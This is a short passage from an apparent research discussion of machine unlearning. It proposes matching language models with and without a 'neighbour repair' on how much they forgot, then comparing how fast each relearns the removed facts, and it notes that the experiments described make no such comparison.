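A more direct test would remove the same facts from a language model with and without a neighbour repair, match the two resulting models on how much they forgot, and then train both on the same relearning data. If the repaired model recovered the facts faster, the repair would have made the forgetting easier to reverse. None of the language-model experiments described here makes that comparison.
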